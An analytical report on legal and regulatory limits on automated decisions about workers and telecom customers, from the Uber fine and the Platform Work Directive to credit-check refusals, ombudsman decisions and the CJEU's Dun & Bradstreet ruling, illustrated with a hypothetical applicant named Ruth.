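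The authority decided that these were solely automated decisions and that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes this finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, notes in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations.

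The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The legal maximum is 4%. The same group of drivers had already prompted two other Dutch fines, of €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million for sending their data to the United States.

Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings, and said that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

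If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the most serious part of the authority's case fails. Uber's records of who reviewed those accounts, and what the reviewers did, should therefore matter a great deal in the appeal.

The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published its own total, so the number of drivers who lost income is unclear.

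In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted the argument about brief suspensions, finding that a temporary block on a driver's access to Uber had no lasting effect and so was not a significant decision. The Dutch authority now takes the opposite view, because a driver earns nothing from Uber while suspended. This seems the better view for anyone who depends on the app for a living, although it might be hard to defend for a ten-minute suspension. Phone companies could face the same question when software blocks a number for a few hours.

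Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. Courts often reduce or annul large fines on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

The outcome might have been different under the UK's new rules, but Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that Uber's process would have been illegal there without the required safeguards for drivers.

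### The Uber and Ola rulings

The authority found no human involvement at all, so its fine does not show how much would be enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question more directly on 4 April 2023, when it ruled in cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company.

In one of the Uber cases, the company had closed the accounts of drivers from the UK and Portugal after accusing them of fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialist team then investigated and decided. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court concluded that the staff's part was little more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before it closed their accounts, and had not shown that the staff were suitably qualified.

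These objections roughly match the regulators' tests. The one about qualifications concerns competence, and the one about the missing conversation concerns evidence, since an employee who sees only the software's fraud signals can't learn that a driver detoured around a closed road. The ruling also shows why records matter. Only Uber knew what its staff had done, and it lost because it could not show that they had done enough.

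The Ola ruling was about decisions that came before any account closure. Drivers wanted to know how the company's software rated them, and the court held that Ola had to explain the automated fraud scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work. A company therefore can't avoid the rules just by having a person make the last decision if software has already determined how much work a driver gets. The CJEU reasoned similarly about credit scores in SCHUFA eight months later.

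The court did not say what would have been enough. A company that phoned each driver and used trained investigators would be in a much stronger position than Uber was, but it could still lose under these rulings.

### Account closures under the Platform Work Directive

The EU has since made a stricter rule, in its Platform Work Directive of 2024, for drivers, couriers and others who get work through a digital platform, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

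Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It expressly covers suspensions, so a platform would gain nothing by arguing that a suspension was brief.

The platform must give the worker written reasons for the decision by the day it takes effect, and provide someone to discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. These rights apply even if software only supported the decision, which avoids much of the argument over the word "solely".

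Requiring a person to act first could be dangerous if it delays an urgent suspension. A platform that receives a report of a violent driver at 3 a.m. could still suspend the account at once, but only if someone with the authority to decide is on duty. Arranging that is harder for a small company than for Uber.

Like the GDPR, the directive could allow approval without real review, since a person who approves every closure has in some sense taken the decision. It partly addresses this by requiring platforms to have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee their systems, and by protecting those staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding the software. But it doesn't specify how closely they must look at each case.

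It does not help customers. A phone company that closes a customer's account only has to follow the general rules, even if the customer needs the number for work.

### Two logs of the same decision

Suppose Ruth's phone company now sends every red "decline" label to an employee before telling the applicant. The two invented logs below show how the employee might handle her application.

| | Nominal review | Real review |
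|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 40 seconds | 14 minutes, with the decision on hold overnight |
| Material opened | The score and the red label | The application, the credit file and the unpaid bill behind the score |
| Questions to Ruth | None | Asked when she moved in; received her lease |
| Reason entered | "Score below threshold", as in the day's other 399 cases | The debt is in another person's name and is older than the tenancy |
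| Authority | A manager must approve any override, and overrides count against the employee's targets | The employee can accept an applicant herself, with no effect on her targets |
| Outcome | Refusal confirmed | Override: contract offered |

Either log could support a claim that an employee reviewed the application before the company decided. But the first contains almost no evidence that she could have decided differently. She did not open the credit file, so she could not have seen the wrong name on the debt. Even if she had, she would have needed a manager's approval to change the decision, and asking for it would have hurt her own results.

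The second review would have been real even without the override. If the debt had been Ruth's, the same employee could have spent the same 14 minutes and refused her, and the log would have contained a reason specific to her, such as the date of the bill and her answer when asked about it.

A company could try to disguise nominal reviews as real ones, for instance by giving staff a menu of detailed reasons to choose from. A regulator could check for this by comparing the reasons with the computer's record of which files the employee opened and for how long. Ruth would find this much harder because, although she can ask for her personal data, she can't compare her case with the other 399. Rijo says that most people discover that software made a decision about them by asking for their data.

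With the first log, the refusal still counts as solely automated, so Ruth keeps her legal right to human intervention. She loses that right with the second, because a person was meaningfully involved.

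## What have phone companies and their regulators promised?

A phone company could promise Ruth a real review even where the law does not require one. Several operators have published principles for their use of AI, and these usually mention human control. But they leave out most of what Ruth would need to know to hold a company to its promise: which decisions it covers, who reviews them, how long a review takes and what the company will do if the decision was wrong.

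### What operators have published

The Norwegian operator Telenor comes closest to promising human intervention. In its AI principles, it commits to giving a human with appropriate training final power over any AI-driven decision that would "significantly impact human values", and to making that person accountable for the decision.

It is hard to tell whether this covers Ruth. Telenor counts fairness, dignity and privacy among human values, and refusing her over a stranger's debt seems unfair. But the company could reply that one lost contract is not a significant effect, and its principles include no examples that would settle this. They also don't specify what the human has to do, so even an employee who confirms 400 refusals a day has the final power over each one.

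The Spanish group Telefónica has had AI principles since October 2018. They require AI to remain under human control and its decisions to be explainable, but they mostly guide staff who design products. They give customers no way to have a decision reviewed.

Swisscom, Switzerland's largest operator, has a Data Ethics Board that examines high-risk AI systems. *AI ethics* (2025) lists the board's questions. The board asks how people will control a system's results, what will stop users from trusting it blindly, whether people can opt out of dealing with it, and what happens if it causes damage, including any compensation. The document contains only the questions, so a customer can't learn from it how any system did or whether she would be compensated.

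The trade body GSMA advises operators to determine "an appropriate level" of human oversight, which leaves the choice to each company. The GSMA is more concrete about accountability, giving the example of the Australian operator Telstra, which remains responsible for the performance of AI systems it buys from other firms.

The UK, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States have also published principles for the industry through the Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT). According to *電気通信産業における AI の導入に関する原則*, a Japanese translation of their joint statement, people should be able to override AI in important functions and in decisions with large-scale effects. Organisations should also offer simple and effective redress to individuals they harm. In one example, a customer who asks an AI system about a bill should know that she is dealing with AI, understand how it decides and have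 a remedy if it makes a mistake.

| Text | Decisions covered | Reviewer | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor | Those that significantly affect "human values"; no examples | A human with appropriate training | None | None |
| Telefónica | None named | None named for customers' cases | None | None |
| Swisscom | None named; the questions apply to high-risk systems | None named; the board asks how human control will work | None | None promised; the board asks about compensation |
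| GSMA | None named | None named | None | None |
| GCOT | Those with large-scale effects | Humans who can intervene and override | None | Redress for people harmed, with no amount or form |

All five texts set out aims rather than rules. Operators have a reasonable case for keeping principles general, since they want them to suit several countries and future technologies. Telenor also has internal guidelines and playbooks for particular uses of AI, which may protect its customers better than the principles suggest, but Ruth can't rely on them because she has never seen them.

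The texts also contain no evidence that operators keep their promises. None of them reports how many automated decisions staff reviewed or overrode, or how many customers received a remedy.

### Turning a principle into a rule

Telefónica describes how it applies its principles internally. While designing a product that uses AI, the manager responsible for it fills in an online questionnaire. The company logs the answers for review and emails the manager recommendations and a list of unresolved issues. A manager with doubts can consult a colleague known as a Responsible AI Champion and then a group of experts. Serious problems go to the company's Responsible Business Office.

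This procedure can catch a badly designed system before it affects anyone, but it relies on managers to assess their own products, which they presumably want to launch. It also does not list decisions that software is forbidden to make alone.

An operator that wanted such a list would first have to inventory every system that makes or recommends decisions about customers. The inventory should include software bought from other firms and simple scorecards that nobody at the company calls AI. Otherwise the system that refused Ruth might be left out.

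The operator could then sort the systems into risk tiers by how much harm a wrong decision would do and how easily staff could undo it. Software that routes network traffic would go in the lowest tier and software that disconnects customers in the highest. For the highest tier, the operator would write down which decisions must involve a person.

None of the published principles specifies a decision, a reviewer, a deadline and a remedy. A hypothetical rule for unpaid bills could specify all four. Software could not disconnect a customer until an employee with the power to stop it had read the account. If the customer objected, a different employee would decide within two working days, and the phone would stay on in the meantime. If the company had already disconnected someone by mistake, it would restore service the same day and refund the charges.

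It would also cost money. If the software proposed 300 disconnections a day and each account took ten minutes to read, the company would need 50 hours of staff time a day, or about seven full-time employees. That expense gives an operator a reason to keep its list short or to publish only a principle.

### What UK providers told Ofcom

In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began a review of how AI affects telecoms customers. Comms Council UK, a trade body whose members include network operators, resellers and suppliers, sent a reply. Its *Ofcom Call for Views* (2026) describes "widespread caution" among members about letting AI make binding decisions on contracts, complaints, disconnections or compensation without human review.

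The members worried mainly about accuracy and hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Some had found that their chatbots got company policies wrong or oversimplified them, even when drawing on the company's own website. Those members now have staff check the answers before customers see them.

This attitude is encouraging, but it doesn't commit any provider to anything. Comms Council UK is also especially concerned with smaller providers, so its reply is weak evidence about the largest operators. The worry about hallucinations suggests that members were thinking mostly of generative AI, the kind that writes text. A provider could keep its chatbot away from contracts and still let credit-scoring software refuse Ruth within seconds.

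The trade body suggested that customers should be able to reach a person whenever they ask, when they are or may be vulnerable, and when a decision involves disconnection, debt, a serious complaint or a material change to their service. It also asked Ofcom for examples of cases that AI should not handle alone. The trade body's list resembles the one an operator would need for its highest tier, but a customer who reaches a person may not get a fresh decision from them.

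Comms Council UK wanted guidance on these points and saw no clear case for new rules. It argued that Ofcom's existing rules already require fair treatment and proper handling of complaints, and that heavy AI-specific duties could favour the largest companies. Smaller providers often buy their AI tools and can't carry out deep technical checks on them. However, a provider could ignore guidance more easily than a rule, which is a drawback for customers.

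The consumer group Which? (2026) also replied in March. It focused on customer service and asked that chatbots clearly tell people how to reach a human, but it did not ask for a person to make particular decisions. It warned that the UK's looser rules on automated decisions might encourage companies to set personalised prices, which vulnerable customers could find harder to challenge. It had not seen AI used this way in telecoms. Which? also noted there is little independent research on how UK providers use AI.

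Ofcom published its initial assessment, *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026), on 25 September. It concludes that current rules give firms enough certainty to invest responsibly, but Ofcom expects new problems soon over transparency, accountability and customers' consent. The accompanying press release, *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, reports that Ofcom found "limited evidence" that AI had systematically harmed telecoms customers. Ofcom also found that companies were generally cautious and restricted what their AI tools could do.

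That matches the trade body's report of few complaints about AI. But a customer who doesn't know that software refused her won't mention AI in her complaint, so the count may be too low. The survey figures in the release measure how customers use AI, not how often companies use it to make decisions about them. Ofcom found that 8% of online adults had used an AI tool in connection with their telecoms services, including 2% who had used one to complain.

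Ofcom's enforcement record also doesn't show whether providers are as cautious in practice as they told the regulator. *How our consumer supervision work protects telecoms customers* (Luna-Esteban, 2026) lists what Ofcom achieved over 18 months. Ofcom worked with ten providers to improve how they handle complaints, and in July 2026 it fined Virgin Media £28 million after finding that customers struggled to cancel their broadband. None of the listed results concerns automated decisions.

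### When a chatbot refuses a request

Suppose Ruth does get her contract, and the company bills her twice for the handset. She asks its chatbot for a refund, but it refuses because the billing system shows two orders. Refusing that refund may be too minor to count as a significant decision. If so, the data protection safeguards would not apply, and she would have to rely on the company's complaints procedure.

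At present, a UK chatbot would probably not decide the matter. Which? found that existing chatbots did not appear able to process refunds, and that providers' websites were likely to direct customers with billing requests to a phone line. AI agents that could give refunds would be more convenient, as Which? thought, but they could also refuse them.

BT told the trade press that AIMEE, the chatbot of its mobile brand EE, handles about 60,000 conversations a week and resolves roughly half. Which? compares this with the 44% of BT customers' problems that were resolved at first contact in 2024, mostly by phone, but warns that the two figures measure slightly different things. Even if AIMEE does as well as the staff, it leaves about 30,000 conversations a week unresolved. The figures don't show how many of those customers reached a person and how many gave up.

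Passing Ruth's case to a person can go wrong in several ways. For example, the chatbot may not recognise that it should hand over. That is easy to recognise if she types "I want to speak to someone", but harder if she is in distress and doesn't ask. Comms Council UK warns that AI may miss subtle signs of vulnerability that a trained person would notice.

The employee then needs Ruth's evidence. Providers often use AI to summarise a customer's earlier contacts so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. But if the summary leaves out Ruth's statement that she ordered only one handset, the employee starts from the same mistake as the chatbot. Staff should be able to open the original messages.

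Finally, as with any human intervention, the employee must have the authority to change the outcome, which here means giving the refund.

The company can't escape responsibility by blaming the chatbot or its supplier. Ofcom and three other UK regulators recently issued a joint statement on AI agents, which are systems that act without instructions at each step. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators' position is that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do.

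### What Ofcom's complaints rules guarantee

Ofcom's complaints code gives Ruth more definite rights than any operator's AI principles. Under the code as set out in Ofcom (2021), a provider must accept complaints by phone, post, and email or web form, investigate them promptly, and promptly tell the customer the outcome. If Ruth replies that she is still dissatisfied and the provider won't offer anything different, it must immediately send her a letter explaining how to take the case to an independent dispute scheme, free of charge.

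She can also go to the scheme if the company takes too long. Ofcom cut the wait from eight weeks to six on 8 April 2026 (*Quicker complaints resolution and more money in your pocket*). Ofcom's *General Conditions of Entitlement* (2023) require providers to belong to a scheme and comply with its decisions. Luna-Esteban reports that Ofcom found five smaller companies outside any scheme and got them to sign up.

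The code still has gaps on AI. It does not require a person to decide the complaint, so software could investigate and reject Ruth's complaint about being charged twice. Staff who talk to customers must be trained to recognise a complaint, but the code has no equivalent requirement for chatbots. If the chatbot treats "you charged me twice" as a billing question, the company may not record a complaint, and Ruth may have trouble proving when her six weeks began. She would be safer writing to the complaints address.

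The company may also treat a complaint as resolved if it has told the customer the outcome, explained her options and heard nothing for 28 days. Someone who overlooks an automated email could have her complaint closed without having agreed to anything.

In September Ofcom clarified that companies should make it very clear when a customer is dealing with generative AI. It also said it "would be concerned" if AI tools became "gatekeepers" that kept customers from the support channels companies must provide. That concern could apply to an automated phone line that never transfers the caller. It is weaker than a right to speak to a person, and weaker still than a right to have a person decide.

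Under the code, Ofcom requires providers to record each complaint, keep the correspondence for at least a year and count how many complaints they resolve each month. But providers don't have to record whether software made the original decision or whether they reversed it. If they did, Ofcom could calculate how often each provider reverses automated decisions.

### Ireland's guidance on AI in disputes

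Ireland's Commission for Communications Regulation (ComReg) published guidance in October 2026 on using AI to prepare what customers and providers submit in disputes before the regulator. The guidance does not cover a provider's decisions about its customers. ComReg (2026) says that AI should not replace human judgement, and that people who use it must check the facts and references themselves.

According to the law-firm summary in Legal 500's *ComReg Publishes Guidance On The Use Of AI In End-user Dispute Resolution* (2026), each side must disclose any use of AI and remains responsible for everything it submits. It must also verify AI-generated material against authoritative sources, and may not use any AI tool to do so.

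If Ruth lived in Dublin and her phone company used AI to write its defence, someone at the company would have to check that the second order existed. That could expose the mistake, but only after she took the dispute to the regulator, ComReg. Ruth would have the same duties if she used AI to write her complaint. ComReg may ask for an overlong submission to be shortened, and may treat inaccurate AI-generated content as an abuse of process. These rules are probably harder on a customer writing alone than on a company with a legal department.

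Legal 500 expects the guidance to indicate how ComReg will view companies' use of AI more generally, including with customers. That is a lawyer's prediction, and the guidance gives Ruth no right to have a person reconsider her refund.

Ireland's ordinary complaints rules are more useful to her. Since March 2026, providers have had to send a formal response within ten working days of the customer first raising the problem, according to the trade publication GRC Report. They must act even if she used the wrong channel, such as a general customer service line. This rule might also cover a complaint typed into a chatbot. If that fails, ComReg offers free informal help and then a formal procedure, conducted mainly on paper. The formal procedure costs €15, according to ComReg's *dispute resolution* page.

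Since 3 July, people in Ireland buying financial products or services have had a legal right to refuse to deal with an AI chatbot and speak to a human instead, according to *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human* (Hosford and Burne, 2026). The right comes from an EU directive on financial contracts made at a distance (Cox, 2026, *Klienti finančních institucí v Irsku získávají právo hovořit s člověkem místo chatbota*). It might help Ruth if she took out a separate loan for her handset, but not if she were disputing her phone bill.

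## How does a phone company reassess a refused contract?

The operators' AI principles give Ruth little to rely on, but in the UK, Three and Vodafone each publish a procedure for people who fail a credit check. Under either procedure, the company would look at her refusal again, though neither company explains what would persuade it to accept her.

### From application to refusal

An applicant gives Vodafone her name, address and bank details, and perhaps her income and expenses. Vodafone checks her personal details against the electoral roll and confirms her bank account through outside data services. It then shares her details with the credit reference agencies Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, which keep records of people's debts and payments.

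According to Three's *Credit Checking*, the agencies send back fraud prevention information as well as a financial history. The company can therefore refuse an applicant because she seems unlikely to pay or because it doubts her identity, and the refusal may look the same to her either way.

Software typically turns the information into a score and compares it with a threshold. Vodafone uses its own scoring system, so someone with a high score from a credit agency can still fail. Its sales advisers see only whether the customer passed and which other plans she could have, so an adviser in the shop can't explain a refusal or notice a mistake in it.

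Suppose Ruth's company accepts anyone with at least 600 points. Her record would earn her 680, but the previous tenant's unpaid bill lowers her score by 120 points, to 560.

Every check also leaves a "search footprint" on Ruth's credit file, which other lenders may see. The ombudsman in Mr P's case said that making too many applications in a short time is a common reason for refusal. Applying repeatedly could make another refusal more likely, so she is better off appealing.

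### Asking for a second decision

Three lets applicants ask, by email or post, for a person to reassess an automated decision. They must ask within 14 days of the application, not the refusal, so a customer who waits a week for an answer has only a week left. Article 22C, the UK's rule on safeguards for automated decisions, sets no such deadline. It is unclear whether Three could refuse a later request if the decision was solely automated.

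The deadline is awkward for Ruth because she also needs the credit agency to remove the debt from her file, and the agency normally has a month to respond. She should send Three her lease at once, without waiting for the corrected file.

Vodafone has an appeal form and asks applicants to have extra information ready, such as their latest credit report. It doesn't promise that a person will decide the appeal, although in Mr P's case a credit team did. It doesn't publish a reversal rate but warns that "only a small number of appeals are successful".

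Most of the refusals may have been correct, but applicants may also not know what to send, because Vodafone won't tell them what would change its decision. It withholds this to prevent fraud and suggests that they look for clues in their credit reports. Ruth would probably find the stranger's debt that way, but someone whose report shows no obvious problem would have to guess.

### Mr P's appeal

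An operator can review a refusal within days, but the customer may learn little from the review. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, Mr P failed Vodafone's credit check on 11 August 2025. The shop sent an appeal form to the company's Credit Assessment team, which upheld the refusal. By 20 August, Vodafone had also rejected his complaint, saying that it had made no error and could not tell him why he had failed.

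The ombudsman's published decision does not record what the credit team examined, or whether Mr P had given it anything new. He said his credit score was excellent, but he could not answer the evidence against him because he did not know what it was.

He then took the case to the ombudsman service, where an investigator sided with Vodafone. Mr P disagreed, so an ombudsman made the final decision. She listed common reasons for refusing credit, including a short credit history, late payments, an address the lender can't confirm, a financial link to someone with poor credit, and errors on the credit file, but stressed that these were only examples. Mr P could have corrected an error on his file fairly quickly, but a short credit history would take years to fix, and he still didn't know whether either applied to him.

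The ombudsman could examine Vodafone's information, and she found its decision reasonable. But such a review might miss a mistake like the one in Ruth's file, because an outsider would see an unpaid bill at Ruth's address and a rule that penalises unpaid bills. Ruth is most likely to recognise that the bill belongs to someone else, but she can't if nobody shows it to her.

### Two refusals by EE

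Two complaints against EE, both decided by the same ombudsman, show what the Financial Ombudsman Service will examine and what it leaves to the lender. In *DRN-5402362*, Mr W, an existing EE customer, applied in November 2024 for finance to buy a handset. EE refused, although a credit agency rated his score "excellent" and EE had accepted his partner. He asked for a review and sent his credit report, but EE said only that it had followed its credit scoring policies.

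Mr W received EE's notes with parts blacked out and suspected that those parts hid a mistake. The ombudsman read the full notes and found that EE had used the correct personal information, and that the blacked-out parts were employees' details and internal codes for EE's lending criteria. He would not interfere with the criteria.

This check of the data was closer than the one described in Mr P's decision. But the ombudsman still had to recognise any error by himself, because Mr W never saw what the codes meant.

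The other complaint, in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5312178*, was about the reasons given for a refusal. Mr H took out EE broadband in April 2024 and applied a few weeks later for an interest-free loan to buy a phone. EE refused. The ombudsman said that a lender should, where possible, give a customer its main reason for refusing credit, and accepted that EE had done so by telling Mr H that he did not meet its lending criteria.

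That is barely a reason, since anyone a lender refuses has presumably failed to meet its criteria. Mr H suspected that the problem was EE's questions about a bank account he seldom used, which he may have been unsure how to answer. EE did not say whether he had answered them correctly. If wrong answers caused the refusal, he could perhaps have proved his identity in another way.

The ombudsman argued for secrecy because detailed reasons could teach people to manipulate EE's systems. This argument is convincing for fraud checks, because a criminal who learns which question he failed can prepare for it next time. It is much weaker for an unpaid bill. Telling Ruth that the bill counted against her would not help her fake a good payment record, because that record comes from the credit agencies.

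EE told Mr H what types of information it considers, such as public records and linked addresses. It had not told Mr B, the EE customer who received £100, which factors had affected his application. Together, the decisions suggest that a lender should describe the general factors but need not say which counted against a particular customer.

### What the ombudsman can put right

The test in all these cases is what is "fair and reasonable". In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6053019*, the ombudsman explains that she must consider the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice. Although the test is broad, in cases about refused phone loans the ombudsmen mostly ask whether the company made a mistake or treated the customer badly while handling the application.

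Ombudsmen do uphold complaints when they find such a mistake. O2 had blocked a customer from new loans because of a debt relief order, a legal arrangement for people who can't repay what they owe. He completed the order in June 2025 and sent proof. O2 promised to lift the block but did not, and its system refused him again in July. In *DRN-5993369*, the Financial Ombudsman Service awarded him £50 for a delay of about six weeks. The ombudsman could not tell whether O2 would have accepted him without the block.

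Another EE customer passed a first credit check, signed a loan agreement online and paid £30 in advance. EE cancelled the order after he failed the criteria for that type of loan. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6148606*, he received £150 in total, and EE agreed to remove the searches from his credit file. But the ombudsman would not order EE to honour the agreement or reveal its reasons. She said only a court could decide whether EE had broken a contract, and only the financial regulator could make it change its processes.

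In the case that set out the test, O2 made a customer apply seven times in two weeks before it accepted him. Staff told him his orders had disappeared, but O2 later mentioned additional checks and arrears on his account. He received £50 on top of £70 in credits.

In these cases customers received money for delay, confusion and wasted effort, but no ombudsman replaced a refusal with an acceptance. There are too few decisions here to tell how often complaints succeed. The service considered these cases because they involved regulated credit, so it probably couldn't consider a complaint about a refused SIM-only plan, which includes no loan.

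### The €10 contract in Austria

An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led to a stronger right to an explanation in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). After the operator refused the customer, CK, she complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

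It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, yet the operator had refused her because an assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. She could hardly contest that assessment when the explanation she had received was for a different, much better result.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but the firm gave CK nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcement, decided that the firm had done enough, so CK had to go to court again.

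The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the personal data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check the information, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

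The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the poor result, including why it differed from the good score it had shown her. The firm could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court held that neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

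The court linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, so a customer needs it before she appeals. She has a separate right to see her data and check that it is correct.

Trade secrets can still limit what the customer learns, but the firm can't decide that alone. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against hers and may order full or partial disclosure. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

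This is only a partial victory for consumers. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that they still can't directly demand to know how an agency weights their data if it claims secrecy. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK first won in court, and it left the Vienna court to settle the dispute.

### Is a refusal without reasons still lawful?

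In the EU, a company that refuses a customer through a solely automated decision could probably no longer answer her request for an explanation with "you did not meet our criteria", because that doesn't identify which of her data it used. A general list of factors would probably also be inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the credit industry in a circular that an explanation must address the individual's own case.

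The authority applied this standard to an energy contract in September 2025. The credit agency KSV1870 had sent the customer a list of variables and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) dismissed this as trivial, because no other effect is possible. It gave the agency and the energy supplier four weeks to explain which data and statistical principles produced the score, and how each input affected it. According to noyb (2025), the privacy campaign group that represented the customer, the decision was not final and the companies were likely to appeal.

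Vodafone's argument about fraud might still be partly valid. A company could show the authority sensitive details of its fraud checks and ask to withhold them from the customer, much as it would with a trade secret. But the CJEU did not rule on fraud prevention specifically, and a company would find it hard to justify withholding every reason to prevent fraud.

Austrian courts have since set some limits on the right. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a judgment in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested. The lower court had not established that anyone had used the score to make a concrete decision about him, and the possibility that someone had was not enough. Ruth should therefore keep the message refusing her.

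On the same day, the court held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). An agency may be able to leave these statistics out when a customer asks for a copy of her data.

People who borrow to buy a handset may have a further right under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 18(8), in the copy published by Lawplayer, lets a consumer demand human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing. This includes a clear explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18(8) doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a company could not avoid it by having an employee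 confirm the score.

None of this binds the UK. The CJEU ruled after Brexit, and the ombudsman applies a "fair and reasonable" test, which allowed Vodafone and EE to withhold their reasons. The decisions on Mr P, Mr W and Mr H do not discuss whether data protection law entitled them to an explanation. A UK customer might therefore do better to ask the company for her data and an explanation, then complain to the data protection regulator if the answer is inadequate. The EE customer whose order fell through planned to do something similar, because he thought the company had given him incomplete data.

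### What new evidence can change

An explanation is useful only if the reviewer can act on what the customer sends back. Suppose Ruth appeals, and the reviewer corrects the data but applies the same scorecard and 600-point threshold. The last row of the table covers the case where the debt was hers.

| What Ruth sends | What the reviewer changes | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Nothing | 560 | Refused |
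| Her lease, showing that the debt is not hers | Removes the unpaid bill | 680 | Accepted |
| Payslips | Nothing, because the scorecard leaves out income | 560 | Refused |
| Proof that she missed the bill because she was in hospital | Nothing, because the scorecard treats all unpaid bills alike | 560 | Refused |

This kind of review works for wrong records and mistaken identity. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5923268*, a man reported in March 2025 that someone had taken out two O2 phone loans in his name. In June, O2 accepted that the loans were fraudulent and cleared his credit file. He could have failed other credit checks during those three months. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6089028*, O2 corrected another customer's record, but only after several mortgage lenders had turned him down.

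Proof of income helps if the company counts income or lets the reviewer consider it. Vodafone describes a service that lets customers share their bank transactions, which could show a regular salary more reliably than a form. Ruth would have to reveal much of her private spending to get a phone, although the service needs her explicit consent, which she can withdraw later.

An applicant may also have a poor score even when there is no error to correct. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analyses more than 28,000 scores from CRIF, a credit agency whose data the operator Drei uses to assess customers in Austria. CRIF had payment histories for only about 10% of people in the country. Women scored 547 on average and men 522, and the average rose by about 2.6 points with each year of age. At that rate, a 25-year-old would score about 52 points lower on average than a 45-year-old.

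The scores came from about 2,400 people who had joined noyb's campaign, so they may not represent all Austrians. Noyb is also preparing a class action against CRIF. But CRIF itself confirmed that it has no information on income or assets. If a young applicant gets a low score mainly because of his age or address, he has no wrong entry to correct. His appeal can succeed only if the reviewer is allowed to consider other evidence, such as his salary or years of phone bills paid on time.

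Part of this problem may shrink. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), Austria's Supreme Court has ruled that credit agencies may not collect data that address publishers hold for marketing. CRIF had obtained most of its address data that way.

Even a successful reassessment can come too late. In the energy case, the customer applied in October 2023 and received a welcome email and a refusal within the same minute. He said his risk score was 403, and the supplier appears to have refused everyone at 400 or above. After he objected, the credit agency rechecked the score by hand and improved it. The supplier offered him a contract on a less favourable tariff in January 2024, but by then he had signed with a competitor at a worse price than he had originally applied for.

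The Austrian authority nevertheless accepted that the supplier had to automate its first decisions. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and spending half an hour on each would have taken 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. That is a good reason not to have a person read every application, but a much weaker reason not to review refusals promptly. If the supplier refused one applicant in ten and all of them appealed, the reviews would take about 300 hours a month, the work of roughly two employees.

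### Other ways to get a phone

A company can also offer a refused applicant a lower-risk product. EE offered Mr W a monthly plan without a handset. Vodafone suggests that some people who fail the check for a phone loan may still qualify for a SIM-only plan, and it sells pay-as-you-go plans and data SIMs without a credit check.

These offers keep people connected, but Ruth would have to pay the full price of a handset or keep her old one. If she took a prepaid plan without appealing, the stranger's debt would also stay on her file, where the next lender could see it.

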